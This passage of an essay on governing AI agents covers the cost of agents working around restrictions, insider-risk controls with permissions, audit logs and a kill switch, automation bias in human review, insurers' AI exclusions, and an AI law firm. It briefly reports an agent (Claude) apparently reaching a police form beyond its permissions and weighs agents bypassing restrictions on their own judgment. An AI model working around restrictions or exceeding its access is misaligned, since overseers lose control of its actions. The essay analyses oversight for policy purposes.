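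Whether the strictness is worthwhile depends on the agent's judgment. Suppose an agent meets a restriction in 500 of its 10,000 tasks. Working around it would be harmless 490 times, saving $50 of staff time each time, and would cause a $10,000 loss each of the other ten times. An agent that always works around the restriction saves $24,500 and loses $100,000. An experienced employee who spots nine of the ten dangerous cases saves the same amount but loses only $10,000. Employers can reasonably give that employee discretion, and they could give it to an agent that had shown the same ability. The Philadelphia tip suggests that at least some models have not shown it.

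In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies that use AI models to treat every advanced model as an insider risk (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). An insider risk is someone with access to important systems who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. Companies already manage powerful employees this way by checking who they are, limiting what they can reach, and logging what they do. Nadella wants the same controls on models and adds that a model provider's assurances do not relieve the company using the model of responsibility.

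Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November, saying every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) compares this to a bank that does not let a brilliant analyst sign for the treasury account. The analyst's ability and authority are separate questions, and many companies now settle both questions for an agent with a single click.

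This approach applies the same principle to agents as to staff, but its details are stricter. Nadella wants tamper-proof evidence of every meaningful action, and an authorised person who can pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Most office workers would find such surveillance intolerable, but employers have no comparable reason to hold back with agents. The power to stop a model resembles the "kill" function that European law requires for trading algorithms.

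Nadella's approach is the better guide for deciding what access to give an agent, because it does not rely on the agent's good behaviour. Microsoft's code helps only if training makes models follow it, and the company had not yet used the draft in training. The two also work together, since permissions could have kept Claude away from the police form, and a habit of stopping when in doubt might have helped where the permissions had a gap.

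### How well people check an agent's work

Human review is the most common reason companies give for accepting a less accurate agent. An insurer can meet a 2% error threshold with an agent that gets 5% of claims wrong if a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. But the result depends on the reviewer's catch rate, and people tend to approve what a machine proposes, as doctors do when they check decision support software.

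Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in AI advice affect physicians' diagnoses in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan. They gave 44 physicians six written cases along with diagnostic advice from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received sound advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 7 to 21.

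Those averages understate the effect of a wrong answer, because the second group received good advice in half its cases. If those physicians scored 84.9% when the advice was good, they would have scored about 62% when it was wrong, some 23 points lower. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small and used written cases, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a clinic, where a doctor can examine the patient but has less time to think.

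Experience helps human supervisors catch an AI system's errors, but not enough to make them reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

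Reviewing an agent's work may get harder as the agent improves. Someone who checks 100 files a day from an agent with a 2% error rate sees two mistakes, and may spend most of the day approving correct work. The reviewer often cannot check the agent's reasoning either. Herbosch points out that when nobody can verify how a system reached its answer, a supervisor can only test the answer by some other method, if one exists. A doctor can use medical training to do this, but a customer with no expertise cannot. Nadella wants models to show their reasoning, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to ensure that what a model writes reliably reflects its actual reasoning.

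An insurer can at least measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice them, and an insurer could similarly slip files with known errors into the review queue. If reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate would be 60%, give or take about seven points. If the agent got 5% of claims wrong, between about 1.7% and 2.3% of all claims would still be wrong after review. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones, since reviewers who notice a missing signature may still overlook a misread exclusion. Utah could have tested Doctronic's physicians this way before counting their approvals as evidence.

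Human review can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A reviewer who has 30 seconds per file and misses an error is in this position. The company can say that a person approved the decision, even though the reviewer didn't have time to assess it. A regulator that accepts human review in place of a higher bar should therefore ask for the measured catch rate and the time allowed per file, not just confirmation that a human was involved.

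### Insurers and simultaneous claims

Liability is worth little to a victim if the company cannot pay. The usual model for solving this is car insurance, which drivers must carry. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to sue a software company. Insurers also have a reason to find out how dangerous a system is, because they lose money if they charge too little. In principle, their prices could discourage some of the deployments that a stricter standard would forbid.

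Since late 2025, however, some insurers have sought to limit their coverage of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain business policies. WR Berkley proposed one exclusion that would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, also issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

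The insurers worried more about many agents failing together than about how often agents fail. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims at once.

These exclusions weaken the case for human-equivalent standards backed by liability. If a small firm's bookkeeper makes an expensive mistake, the firm's insurance may pay the client. If the firm replaces the bookkeeper with an agent and its policy excludes AI, the client still has a good legal claim, but the firm may not have the money to pay it. A government could make insurance compulsory for agents, as it does for cars, but this would amount to a ban if no insurer would cover them. Any insurer that did offer cover would set the deployment standard through its conditions.

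Some companies want to write those conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up whose founders include a former Anthropic employee, launched a standard for agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. The standard covers areas including security, reliability and accountability, and the company combines it with independent audits and insurance. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to test for them rigorously, but only for those that lead to a claim. A start-up that needs customers may also be tempted to make its standard easy to pass.

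The Canadian company Armilla took a narrower approach in 2025 with a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a system first, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than it did in that test. If a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly in the test, a customer's loss from one of the expected 5% of wrong answers would not by itself trigger a payment, but a fall to 85% could. The company using the chatbot must still decide whether 95% is good enough. Air Canada could not have relied on such a policy to cover its payment to Moffatt unless its chatbot had become less accurate.

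### An AI law firm under the ordinary rules

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that delivers its services through AI. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system can write a polite reminder for £2, draft a formal demand and prepare the court documents. Many such debts are too small to justify a solicitor's usual fee, so the realistic alternative for some clients is to write off the money.

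The regulator did not create a separate licence or set an accuracy threshold. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, as they would for a trainee's work, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other law firms. Before authorising it, the regulator checked how the firm would control the quality of its work, keep information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented facts. The system needs the client's approval for every step. It is not allowed to suggest case law, because language models are prone to making cases up.

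The ban on case law is stricter than any restriction on human solicitors, and a court case soon showed a reason for it. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a solicitor who had relied on a client's AI-assisted research, in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had not checked them, despite being personally accountable and at risk of losing the right to practise. Restricting what an AI may do protects clients when accountability fails to make people supervise it carefully.

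Garfield.Law's co-founder Philip Young, a former litigator, planned to check every output at first and move to sampling later. The firm's low prices make it hard to keep checking everything. If a solicitor's time costs £100 an hour, reading a £2 letter for 72 seconds uses up the whole fee. Sampling is reasonable for reminders, since a bad one does little harm and the client sees it before it goes out. A mistake in a court document could stop the client from recovering the debt, so the firm has good reason to keep reading every page of those.
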